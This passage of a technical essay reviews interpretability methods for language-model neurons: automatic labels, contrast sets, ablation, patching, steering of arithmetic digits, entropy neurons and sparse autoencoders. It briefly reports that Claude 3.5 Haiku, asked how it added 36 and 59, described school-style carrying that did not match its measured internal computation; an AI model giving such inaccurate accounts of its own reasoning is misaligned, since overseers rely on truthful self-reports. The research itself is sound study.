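| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

The first row describes the informal check most people make when they read a neuron's top examples and agree that the label fits. This check cannot detect a label that is too broad, because every top example that fits "plus sign in equations" also fits "mathematics" and "text". The second row resembles the method Bills and colleagues used. Sampling so many top inputs makes the correlation behave more like the check in the first row.

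Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks. They included F1, and correlation when the inputs weren't chosen for their high activations. Most of the failures had the same cause as the problem with the title neuron in Pythia, which is that false alarms barely change some scores when a neuron fires rarely. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum, so a score that passes could still be misleading in other ways.

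### Newer labels

The labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are among the best available for a complete open model. Choi and colleagues had a small model write 25 candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. On 100 random neurons, the chosen labels averaged 0.61, while labels from a human expert averaged 0.55. The researchers had trained the simulator on similar automatic labels, which may have favoured the model's labels over the expert's. With a simulator without this training, the model's labels averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

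These results suggest that automatic labels are now about as good as an expert's by this measure. They don't show that either kind is accurate, because each test used the 20 strongest excerpts and only five random ones. This mixture is even more lopsided than the one in the table, so it probably gives broad labels higher scores than they deserve. Choi and colleagues say their labels don't represent a neuron's full behaviour, and they mention "bible" neurons that fire on text with no connection to the Bible.

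Other recent methods can give a neuron more than one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this when the neuron's top examples fall into distinct groups, and it reports more accurate descriptions than earlier methods. *NeuronScope* (2026) also divides a neuron's strong activations into groups, then revises each group's label by comparing it with the measured activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that labels improve when they take into account which tokens a unit promotes as well as what activates it. This would help with the neuron in GPT-2 medium that fires before years but makes them less likely.

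Several labels can describe a polysemantic neuron better than one can, but *NeuronScope* still starts from the highest activations, so it can miss what the neuron does at lower ones. One of the scores listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, avoids this by sampling activations from the whole range. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026) still followed the older practice, checking labels for learned features against 10 top activations and 15 random ones.

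### Testing "plus sign in equations"

Suppose the usual procedure labels a neuron "plus sign in equations". The five excerpts that activate it most strongly all contain a plus sign in a formula, and the simulation score is high. The same evidence also fits a neuron that responds to the character "+" anywhere, to addition in any notation, to any operator in a formula, or to formulas in general.

A contrast set, a small group of inputs that each differ from the original in one respect, can distinguish between these possibilities even though most of its inputs would be too rare to appear among five random excerpts. If the label is right, the neuron should fire only on the first input in the table.

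| Input | What it changes | If the neuron fires, it may follow |
|---|---|---|
| "3 + x = 7" | Nothing | The label, or any alternative below |
| "C++" | Same character, in the name of a programming language | The character |
| "+44" at the start of a phone number | Same character, next to digits but with no addition | The character, perhaps only near numbers |
| "A+" as a school grade | Same character, after a letter | The character, perhaps only after letters |
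| "three plus x equals seven" | Same meaning, in words | Addition in any notation |
| "3 − x = 7", measured at the minus sign | Different operator in the same equation | Operators in general |
| "3 x = 7" | No plus sign | Equations in general |

The results are more informative together. A neuron that fires on "C++", "+44" and "A+" but not on the last three inputs responds to the plus sign itself. One that fires on the minus sign and on "3 x = 7" but not on "C++" probably responds to text inside a formula, and its top excerpts happened to contain the plus sign. If a neuron fires on "+44" and "3 + x = 7" but not on "C++" or "A+", "a plus sign next to a number" would be a better description.

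Tokenization can confound the comparison. As with "-", a space before the plus sign can change the token, and in many vocabularies "++" is a single token. A neuron might not activate on "C++" only because the text doesn't contain the token it responds to. Adding "3+x=7" and "C + +" to the set would help distinguish this from real sensitivity to context.

The set also needs varied plus signs that fit the label, in LaTeX and plain text, with numbers and with letters. Anthropic's interpretability researchers report on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a learned feature for "flower" might fire on a description of one flower but not on another. A plus-sign neuron might similarly fire in algebra but not in sums, and testing it only on "3 + x = 7" would miss this. Recording the size of each activation is also better than counting firings. An activation of 6 in equations and 0.3 on "C++" suggests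 a useful label with some noise, but an activation of 5 on "C++" would suggest that the label is wrong.

A contrast set tests only the confusions that someone has thought of. Nobody would have included a fragment of German in a test of the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia-70M. Finding surprises like that requires searching a large and varied corpus, as Huang and colleagues did for their second test, and checking what text produces each level of activation. Even when a neuron passes both tests, they show only that it is selective for plus signs in equations, because neither test changes anything in the model.

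### When a cheap label is useful

The best defence of automatic labels is that they are cheap hypotheses. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 labelling the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or $0.046 per neuron. Their human expert took 3.6 minutes per label, so labelling all 458,752 neurons by hand would take more than 27,000 hours, and that would cover only one sign of each neuron's activation. For learned features, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million of them in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

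Even Huang and colleagues accept that the labels can help researchers explore hypotheses. Choi and colleagues report that people who searched their labels found previously unknown spurious correlations behind some of the model's errors. Labels that are wrong half the time can still be useful if they narrow half a million neurons to 50 candidates and someone then tests them.

The defence fails when nobody tests the labels. Counting the labels that mention mathematics doesn't measure how many mathematical neurons a model has, because the count depends on the corpus and on the labeller's vocabulary. A model may have a plus-sign neuron even if no label contains "plus sign", since that neuron's label might be "symbols related to technical writing". The patching results suggest that using the GPT-2 XL labels to choose which neurons to edit would usually work no better than choosing at random.

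Labels are also most useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. A researcher looking for a neuron that responds to plus signs can probe for one directly, as Gurnee and colleagues did for LaTeX. The simple ranking that did much better than GPT-4's labels in the patching tests works similarly.

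## Testing a proposed role by changing the neuron

Contrast sets and corpus searches can't show what a neuron's activation does in the model. The three main ways to test this are ablation, patching and steering. A successful patch is usually stronger evidence than a successful ablation, and successful steering is stronger still, because each requires a more specific prediction about the output.

### Ablation and the choice of replacement value

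After an ablation, the researcher measures how far accuracy falls or the loss rises. If the model gets worse only at subtraction, it depends on the neuron for subtraction. The result doesn't show what the neuron contributed, because almost any disturbance to a calculation can produce a wrong answer.

The result of a test can depend on which value replaces the neuron's output. Suppose one neuron outputs 3 on the 9% of subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.27. Setting it to zero affects only that 9%, while setting it to its average also raises its output slightly on the rest. Suppose a second neuron outputs −2.1 on the same 9% and −2 on the rest. Setting it to its average changes almost nothing, but setting it to zero removes a nearly constant contribution that later layers may need, so accuracy could fall even though the neuron's output barely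 varies between prompts.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is more likely than replacing it with its average to put later layers in an unfamiliar state. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components had to be kept to maintain good performance when the rest were zeroed than when they were averaged. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in image classifiers. Those networks used ReLU, for which zero is an ordinary activation.

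An average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Nikankin and colleagues used averages over arithmetic prompts, which, unlike averages over web pages, preserve any output a neuron gives on all sums alike.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a neuron's activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Any constant removes the same information about the prompt. So if zeroing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 and the best constant raises it by 0.1, only 0.1 reflects missing information. The paper attributes the other 0.4 to "spoofing", in which the replacement value disrupts later computation.

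### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also miss a real role. Suppose that the correct answer, 158, leads the next most likely answer by 3 logits, and that five neurons each add 1 logit to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2 and the same answer, so each neuron would look useless if tested alone for its effect on accuracy. Removing four of them makes the answer wrong. Measuring logits instead of accuracy would reveal each neuron's contribution.

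Even this measurement can miss the effect of neurons that are exact copies of each other. If a later neuron fires whenever at least one of two copies is active, removing only one copy changes nothing. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand dropout, a training method that switches off random units, by copying information in this way. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make conclusions from single-unit ablation misleading. Researchers can address this by removing neurons in groups, but 3,200 neurons make about 5 million pairs, so they need some idea of which neurons share a role.

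Compensation is a different problem, in which later layers change their behaviour after the ablation. Normalisation alone can cause this. Removing a neuron with a long value vector may shorten the residual stream vector, and the next normalisation step then scales up what remains. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, mention "downstream self-repair" as a complication for any method that reasons about later effects.

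To measure how much later layers compensate for an ablated neuron, a researcher can run the ablation twice, the second time holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. If the logit of "158" falls by 0.2 in the first run and by 1 in the second, the later layers restored 0.8. Later layers can also add to the damage, as when Yu and Ananiadou disabled one neuron in LLaMA 7B and the activations of other important neurons fell.

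### Early evidence that selectivity doesn't predict importance

The best-known warning against inferring a role from selectivity comes from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity index,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 4 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.6. They then zeroed each unit and measured the loss. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. (The "units" in the photograph networks were whole feature maps, each of which applies one detector across the image.)

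*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed the result for comparisons across layers, but also found that selectivity differs greatly from one layer to the next. When the researchers removed growing groups of units within a single layer of a ReLU network, selectivity and importance were positively related. These findings can both be true if some layers have unselective units that the whole network needs and others have selective units that many other units can replace. This is a reason to compare each arithmetic neuron with others in its own layer.

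Ablating neurons in a trained network can't test whether their selectivity helped the network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity early in training impairs learning.

### Information that a model encodes but may not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for language, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's representation, not hidden units. They used three methods to rank the coordinates by importance for grammatical properties such as tense and gender. One used the weights of a linear probe, one chose the coordinates that most helped a probe based on Gaussian distributions, and one took the difference between average values.

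The second method gave the best small sets of coordinates for probing, but it was generally the worst at finding coordinates that changed the model's predictions as intended. The difference in averages usually did worse than the others in the probing tests but best at changing predictions. The coordinates that worked for probing overlapped with those that changed predictions, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on a coordinate that is good for decoding a property.

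The effect in this study also depended heavily on the type of intervention. For gender in Spanish, zeroing the 50 top-ranked coordinates in layer 2 made only 1% of predictions wrong. Shifting the same 50 towards their values for the other gender made 49% wrong, and in 37% of cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model didn't use these coordinates.

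However, the shift was large, up to eight times the difference between the two averages. If a coordinate averages 1 for masculine words and 2 for feminine ones, a value of 1 could become 9. Smaller shifts produced fewer of the intended changes. Shifting the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect. This is a weak control when coordinates are ranked by the difference in averages, because the lowest-ranked ones have the smallest differences and so hardly moved.

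### Patching and unnatural combinations

Patching avoids such extreme values because the new activation comes from a real run on another prompt. If the output moves towards that prompt's answer, the neuron carries some information that differs between the prompts, and later computation uses it.

The prompt that supplies the replacement activation determines which information the test covers. In an example from *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the original prompt is "120+16=" and the replacement activation comes from "543-165=". The two prompts differ in both operands, the operator and the result, so a neuron could score highly by carrying information about any of these.

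More carefully chosen pairs of prompts would test a specific label. If neuron 12439 of layer 24 in Llama 3 8B supports results from 150 to 180, patching its activation from "230 - 68 =" (162) into "226 - 68 =" (158) should change little, because both results are in that range. Patching its activation from "226 - 18 =" (208, outside the range) into the same prompt should lower the logit of 158.

Patching in an activation from a real prompt can still produce a combination of activations that would not occur naturally. For example, two neurons jointly encode the last digit r of a sum as cos(36°(r − 6)) and sin(36°(r − 6)). Their activations are 0.31 and 0.95 for a sum ending in 8, and 1 and 0 for a sum ending in 6. If we patch only the first neuron, from the 6 into the 8, the pair becomes 1 and 0.95. No digit produces this pair, and the closest position on the circle is 7. The patch therefore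 moves the answer to a digit that neither prompt had, and a researcher who expected 6 might wrongly conclude that the neuron has no role in the last digit.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching almost unavoidably creates states that don't occur naturally in the model. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r, taking one coordinate from each of two states can give a point outside the disc, up to √2 r from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They call such a departure from the natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim being tested.

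Liu and Chen tested how serious this could be by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Most of the interventions they trained to change a pronoun's gender succeeded through these pathways. The distance between the altered state and the nearest natural state did not help identify these interventions.

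In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons taking values outside their natural ranges. That is reassuring, although the tasks tested grammar and the interventions changed the residual stream rather than single neurons. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was less clear. In one restricted search on verb agreement, about 30% of the successful interventions showed this dependence.

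Their check would also work for arithmetic neurons. It repeats the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect is lost. The check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range but the combination of values is unnatural.

### Steering the last digit of a sum

Steering requires predicting exactly how the output will change. Du and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B give answers with a chosen digit. This is the most direct published test of the digit-pattern neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described.

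One experiment used 10,000 additions with operands and results up to 999. Patching the neurons in layers 16 to 31 one at a time identified the 320 with the highest average effects, about 0.14% of the neurons in those layers. Zeroing all 320 reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. When 320 random neurons were zeroed instead, accuracy was 92.1%, averaged over three selections.

They then looked for neurons that match a digit of the result, such as "ends in 6", using the prompts with the strongest activations. Only 66 of the 320 (21%) matched any of the patterns. This looks like a contradiction of the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things:

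- Du and colleagues tried only 30 patterns, one for each digit in the ones, tens and hundreds places of the result. The 91% includes ranges, remainders and patterns in the operands, so a neuron for results between 150 and 180 would probably count only towards that figure.
- The 91% covers the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for each operator, whereas the 66 come from the top 320 overall for addition.
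- Du and colleagues describe ranking prompts by the absolute size of the activation. For patterns in the result, Nikankin and colleagues multiplied the activation by the logit that the neuron gives to the correct answer.

The first difference probably matters most.

Du and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons by their weights in a linear classifier instead. For each place, they trained a classifier to predict the digit from all 320 activations, and it was right more than 90% of the time. They measured a neuron's importance for a digit by the absolute value of its weight. This resembles the linear-probe ranking that Antverg and Belinkov tested, so on its own it would identify neurons that are useful to the classifier. The weight also depends on the scale of the activations, since a neuron with activations ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect.

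The steering provides the causal evidence. To change a final 6 into a 7, Du and colleagues zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activations on sums ending in 7, so each attempt could change up to 100 neurons. Over all pairs of digits, the ones digit changed as intended in 81.4% of cases and the tens digit in 68.1%. The hundreds digit did so in 39.0%, even with 100 neurons for each digit.

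Success varied greatly between pairs of digits. Changing a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it into a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. The next table averages the results for the ones digit by the distance between the two digits on a circle from 0 to 9, where 9 is next to 0.

| Steps between the digits | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 68% |
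| 5 | 62% |

Changing 9 into 0 succeeded 99.4% of the time, although these digits are the farthest apart on a straight line. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. The pattern fits a circular code better than ten unrelated rules, which wouldn't explain why 0 is closer to 9 than to 4. But something besides distance also matters, because changing other digits into 3 succeeded 93.6% of the time on average, and changing them into 4 only 59.2%.

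In the few failures that Du and colleagues list, the model sometimes kept its original answer, as with 200 + 460 = 660, and sometimes gave no valid answer. They count an attempt as a success if the answer has the target digit, and they don't report how often the other digits stayed the same. Steering also corrected 213 of 388 answers with a wrong ones digit, though only by using the right digit as the target.

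The method was less successful elsewhere. For the ones digit, it worked 49.4% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. The number of neurons for the 70B model is listed as 50 in the text but 640 in the table's caption. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, the method worked 61.4% of the time with 150 neurons for each digit. All of these rates are far above the about 10% expected if the intervention produced random answers.

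This is strong evidence that the selected groups influence particular digits. It doesn't establish the role of each neuron in a group, because a few of the 50 could produce most of the effect. Steering gives each neuron it sets for the target digit a natural value, but the combination of these values with those of the unchanged neurons may never occur in an ordinary sum.

### Choosing neurons for comparison

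Random neurons are a weak control. If the random sets of 320 came from the same layers, they would contain on average less than one of the 320 arithmetic neurons. Most neurons contribute little to any one sum, so the 92.1% shows only that the model can lose 320 typical neurons without harm. Almost any group of neurons that is highly active on sums would seem important by comparison.

A better comparison uses neurons in the same layer that contribute about as much on the same prompts but have a different proposed role. A neuron's contribution has size |a_i| × |v_i|, so one with an activation of 4 and a value vector of length 0.5 matches one with an activation of 2 and a value vector of length 1. Suppose neuron A has the label "results from 150 to 180" and neuron B has the label "results from 40 to 70". Ablating A should lower the correct answer's logit more on "226 - 68 =" (158) than on "226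 - 170 =" (56), and ablating B should do the reverse. If each ablation lowers the logit equally on both prompts, the neurons do affect the answers, but at least one label is wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for groups in their knockouts, using neurons whose heuristics the prompt didn't satisfy. Du and colleagues similarly report that zeroing the top neurons for a digit greatly reduced accuracy on sums with that digit, but only mildly reduced it on other sums. They say that choosing neurons by how clearly their activations separate one digit from the rest also worked much better than chance, but they give no control figures for steering.

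### Dates, prices and ordinary prose

Even a well-matched control doesn't show whether a neuron's role is limited to arithmetic. An accuracy of 0.3% could mean that the model has lost the ability to add, to produce numbers, or to produce sensible text. Du and colleagues report tests only on arithmetic, so their result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Off-target tests would. The table gives some prompts for a neuron that supposedly promotes subtraction results from 150 to 180.

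| Prompt | Expected continuation | If ablation matters here too, the neuron may |
|---|---|---|
| "90 + 68 =" | 158 | Promote these results after any operator |
| "Marcus Aurelius became emperor in the year AD" | 161 | Promote these numbers even when the model recalls them |
| "The jacket costs $159. At the till, I paid $" | 159 | Promote them even when the model copies them |
| "The bus leaves from stop number" | Some number | Help to produce numbers of any size |
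| "She closed the door and" | A word | Have an unrelated role, or affect predictions in general |

An effect on the date would mean that "subtraction results" is too narrow a description, much as "paper title" was for the neuron in Pythia that also fired on section headings. The neuron could still have a role in subtraction. Single prompts are a start, but a proper test would measure the loss over thousands of dates, prices and passages of prose. Comparing only the most likely token before and after would miss cases where the neuron changes the probabilities but not which token ranks first.

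### A role that works through normalisation

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which are hidden units in the last layer, in several models, including GPT-2 small and LLaMA 2 7B. These neurons have unusually long value vectors that point almost entirely in directions the unembedding ignores. Judged by the logit lens, such a neuron would seem to do almost nothing.

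Its effect comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding reads it. Suppose that the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has length 3 and would give two tokens scores of 15 and 9 before normalisation. Dividing by 3 gives logits of 5 and 3. If these are the only two tokens, the first has a probability of 88%. An entropy neuron now adds a part of length 4 at right angles, which the unembedding ignores. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the logits become 3 and 1.8 and the probability falls to 77%. The first token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident. (Real normalisation divides by a standard deviation or a similar quantity, but the reasoning is the same.)

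To confirm the mechanism in GPT-2 small, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor hardly changed the result for 100 random neurons, but it removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it for some of them. Random neurons are a reasonable baseline because the question is whether it is unusual for a neuron to affect the loss through the normalisation.

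One of the six, neuron 2378 of layer 11, matters most when a passage repeats and the model becomes very sure of the next token. Capping its activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% (entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens). On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

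Entropy neurons could also mislead a search for arithmetic neurons. Suppose patching one makes the model less confident, so the right answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the other prompt's answer rises from 0.001 to 0.003. The indirect-effect score that both Nikankin and Du used would be about 1.06, mostly because the second probability tripled, yet the neuron carries no information about either answer. Searches that include the last layer could pick up such neurons, although neither study reports checking for them. Repeating the patch with the divisor frozen would be a simple check.

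### An audit of neuron 12439

Neuron 12439 of layer 24 in Llama 3 8B suits this audit because its label, "results between 150 and 180", is so clear. The table separates evidence about this neuron from evidence about groups of neurons. "Not reported" means that neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report the test.

| Test | The neuron alone | A group |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on subtractions | High for results from 150 to 180 | Most important neurons match some pattern |
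| Value vector | Promotes numbers in that range | Often promotes matching results |
| Patching | Among the top 200 in its layer, but its score is not given | Not reported |
| Keeping it and averaging other late neurons | Not reported | 3,200 neurons preserve high faithfulness |
| Zeroing | Not reported | Reduces accuracy most on matching prompts |
| Steering to a chosen answer | Not reported | Works for 61.4% of ones digits in subtraction |
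| Matched neuron with another role | Not reported | Partly, through neurons for other heuristics |
| Dates, prices and prose | Not reported | Not reported |

Patching is the only causal test the neuron has passed on its own, and it doesn't check whether the neuron's label is correct. The neuron's activation map covers only operands from 0 to 300, so it can't show what happens for results from 350 to 380. Du and colleagues steered digits rather than ranges, and they don't say whether this neuron was among those they changed for subtraction. The experiments that transferred activations between symbols, code and word problems also tested groups of neurons.

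The missing ablation would be easy to run, and the size of its effect can be predicted from the neuron's value vector. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on "226 - 68 =", and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit of 158 and 0.02 to that of 258. Zeroing the neuron should then lower the first logit by 0.2 and the second by 0.04, ignoring any changes in normalisation or later layers. Changes this small would rarely alter the answer, so the test would have to measure logits over many subtractions, inside and outside the range.

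## Whether neurons or learned features are the better unit

A neuron such as 12439 probably changes the model's answer only slightly, and it may also respond to things that nobody has looked for. Superposition predicts such problems. Instead of relying on neurons, many researchers therefore trained a second network to find units that are easier to describe. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether those units are better.

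### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction belongs to a learned feature. The autoencoder first computes an activation for every learned feature,

f_j = σ(x · e_j + b_j)

and then rebuilds the vector from those activations:

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + … + c

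The vectors e_j and d_j work like a neuron's k_i and v_i, but they come from separate training on recorded activations, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In the classic version, this training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second pushes most of the activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows the purpose of an autoencoder. Feature B alone produces the vector (−0.5, 0.87), so both coordinates are active. An autoencoder with learned features along A, B and C converts this vector into the activations 0, 1 and 0, which identify B. But if A and B occur together, the reconstructed vector is only half as long as the original.

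An autoencoder can have many more learned features than the model has neurons, so unrelated concepts are less likely to have to share a feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 425,984 learned features in total, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons. In the versions used, about 100 features are active at a time in each layer, few enough for a person to look through.

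A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. It therefore approximates the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and later ones.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known arithmetic example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights are not public. To describe a feature, they recorded its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then estimated how the active features influence one another and the answer.

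For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side.

| | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Both operands | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths give the right answer only when combined.

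The features for pairs of last digits differ from the arithmetic neurons described earlier, which are mostly labelled by the result or a single operand. The feature for 6 and 9 fires on those digits in either order, which covers 200 of the 10,000 sums, whereas a unit for all sums ending in 5 would fire on 1,000. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. When they asked Haiku how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught at school.

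They also found that the "6 and 9" feature fired in ordinary text, in a table of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is much stronger evidence of a role than anyone has reported for neuron 12439, because the intervention changed the right digit in text that doesn't look like a sum.

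The result may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their diagrams also describe the transcoder rather than Haiku itself, so each diagram is only a hypothesis about Haiku until an intervention confirms it.

### The drawbacks of learned features

Learned features only approximate the model. Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference by adding "error nodes" for each prompt, but nobody can interpret these nodes, so the explanation has a gap if an important step passes through one.

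Learned features can also split. A small autoencoder might have one feature for LaTeX, while a larger one has separate features for Greek letters, fractions and subscripts. The number of LaTeX features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

Absorption occurs when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose every digit token contains a direction for "digit", and the token "7" also contains a perpendicular direction for "seven", both of length 1. With a separate feature for each direction, "7" activates both at 1, and the penalty is 2. A single feature of length 1 that points midway between the two directions can represent "7" just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is smaller, so training favours the single feature. The "digit" feature then fires on every digit except 7, so the label "digits" is wrong, and few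 people would think to check for the exception.

Arora and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to prefer neurons. But the problems may not affect every method equally. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neither appeared in their transcoders by default.

Each set of learned features is also specific to one set of weights. Nikankin and colleagues could follow heuristic neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B because every saved copy of the model already contains neurons. Following learned features in the same way would require extra training.

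### A "neuron" that isn't one

Some labels for learned features use the word "neuron". One Neuronpedia label for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begins "This neuron activates on LaTeX/math notation tokens". The entry doesn't give the type of unit, but its index is higher than 14,336, the number of neurons in each of the model's MLP layers, so it can't be an MLP neuron. The name of its source contains "resid-post", which refers to the residual stream after a layer, but the index is also too high for one of the stream's 4,096 coordinates. The unit is almost certainly a learned feature from a sparse autoencoder, and the automatic labeller probably used "neuron" as a general word for a unit.

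The entry is weak evidence even for a LaTeX feature. It gives no example texts, so a reader can't check the label. The unit is active on 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000. The tokens it promotes most include "Lance" and ".isDebugEnabled", which have no obvious connection to mathematics.

### Small circuits of neurons

At the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Arora and colleagues presented the main case for returning to neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by testing the coordinates of MLP outputs instead of hidden units, and by using a noisy method to choose the important units.

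They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence, including some with a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and 40 others to test them. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which reverses the test by setting the chosen units to their average values and leaving everything else intact. The ideal completeness score is 0, because a higher score means that units outside the set can still perform part of the task.

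Integrated gradients, the usual method for choosing units, moves an activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and averages the slope of the output along the way. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. For each prompt, RelP treats the attention patterns, the divisors in normalisation and the curved part of each nonlinearity as fixed multipliers, so one slope is enough. RelP halves the result for gated neurons, because it would otherwise count their contribution twice. If a neuron's two factors are 2 and 3, for example, its activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its slope and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12.

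The hundredfold advantage of hidden units over MLP-output coordinates, described earlier, was found using integrated gradients. With that method, circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Using RelP closed the gap. About 200 hidden units gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting one neuron at two token positions as two units. The model has 458,752 neurons. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

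Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron with a clear effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On 50 questions about state capitals, they multiplied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 by various amounts. This could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. Huang and colleagues had found no such single-neuron effect in GPT-2 XL.

### Addition in the same model

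In an appendix, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons like Anthropic's addition features, using the same 10,000 sums. They used AUROC to score how well each neuron's estimated effect on the output separates, for example, sums ending in 7 from all others. In that case, AUROC is the probability that the neuron's estimated effect is higher for a random sum ending in 7 than for a random sum that doesn't. A value of 0.5 means no separation, while 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation. For every last digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best, neuron 10677 of layer 21, scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1.

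They repeated the search for remainders after division by 2 to 9. They found separate neurons with strong scores only for 2 and 5, and for divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the scores were close to chance. This fits the circular code, whose short periods are 2, 5 and 10, better than a collection of rules for arbitrary remainders. The neurons for the tens digit were less precise, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may follow the approximate sum instead.

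They therefore found counterparts to two of Anthropic's feature types, but they didn't search for neurons that respond to a pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9. The scores also rest on estimated effects, which show that a neuron probably contributes to certain answers. Setting the neuron to zero would test this more directly.

### Why a small circuit can contain complicated neurons

Small circuits don't show that neurons are monosemantic. The test for a subject-verb agreement circuit finds the neurons that matter for agreement, and it would give the same result if every one of them also responded to chess or German. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B has 10,000 different behaviours and each uses a circuit of 200 neurons. The circuits would need 2 million neurons if they shared none, but the model has 458,752, so each neuron would belong to more than four circuits on average.

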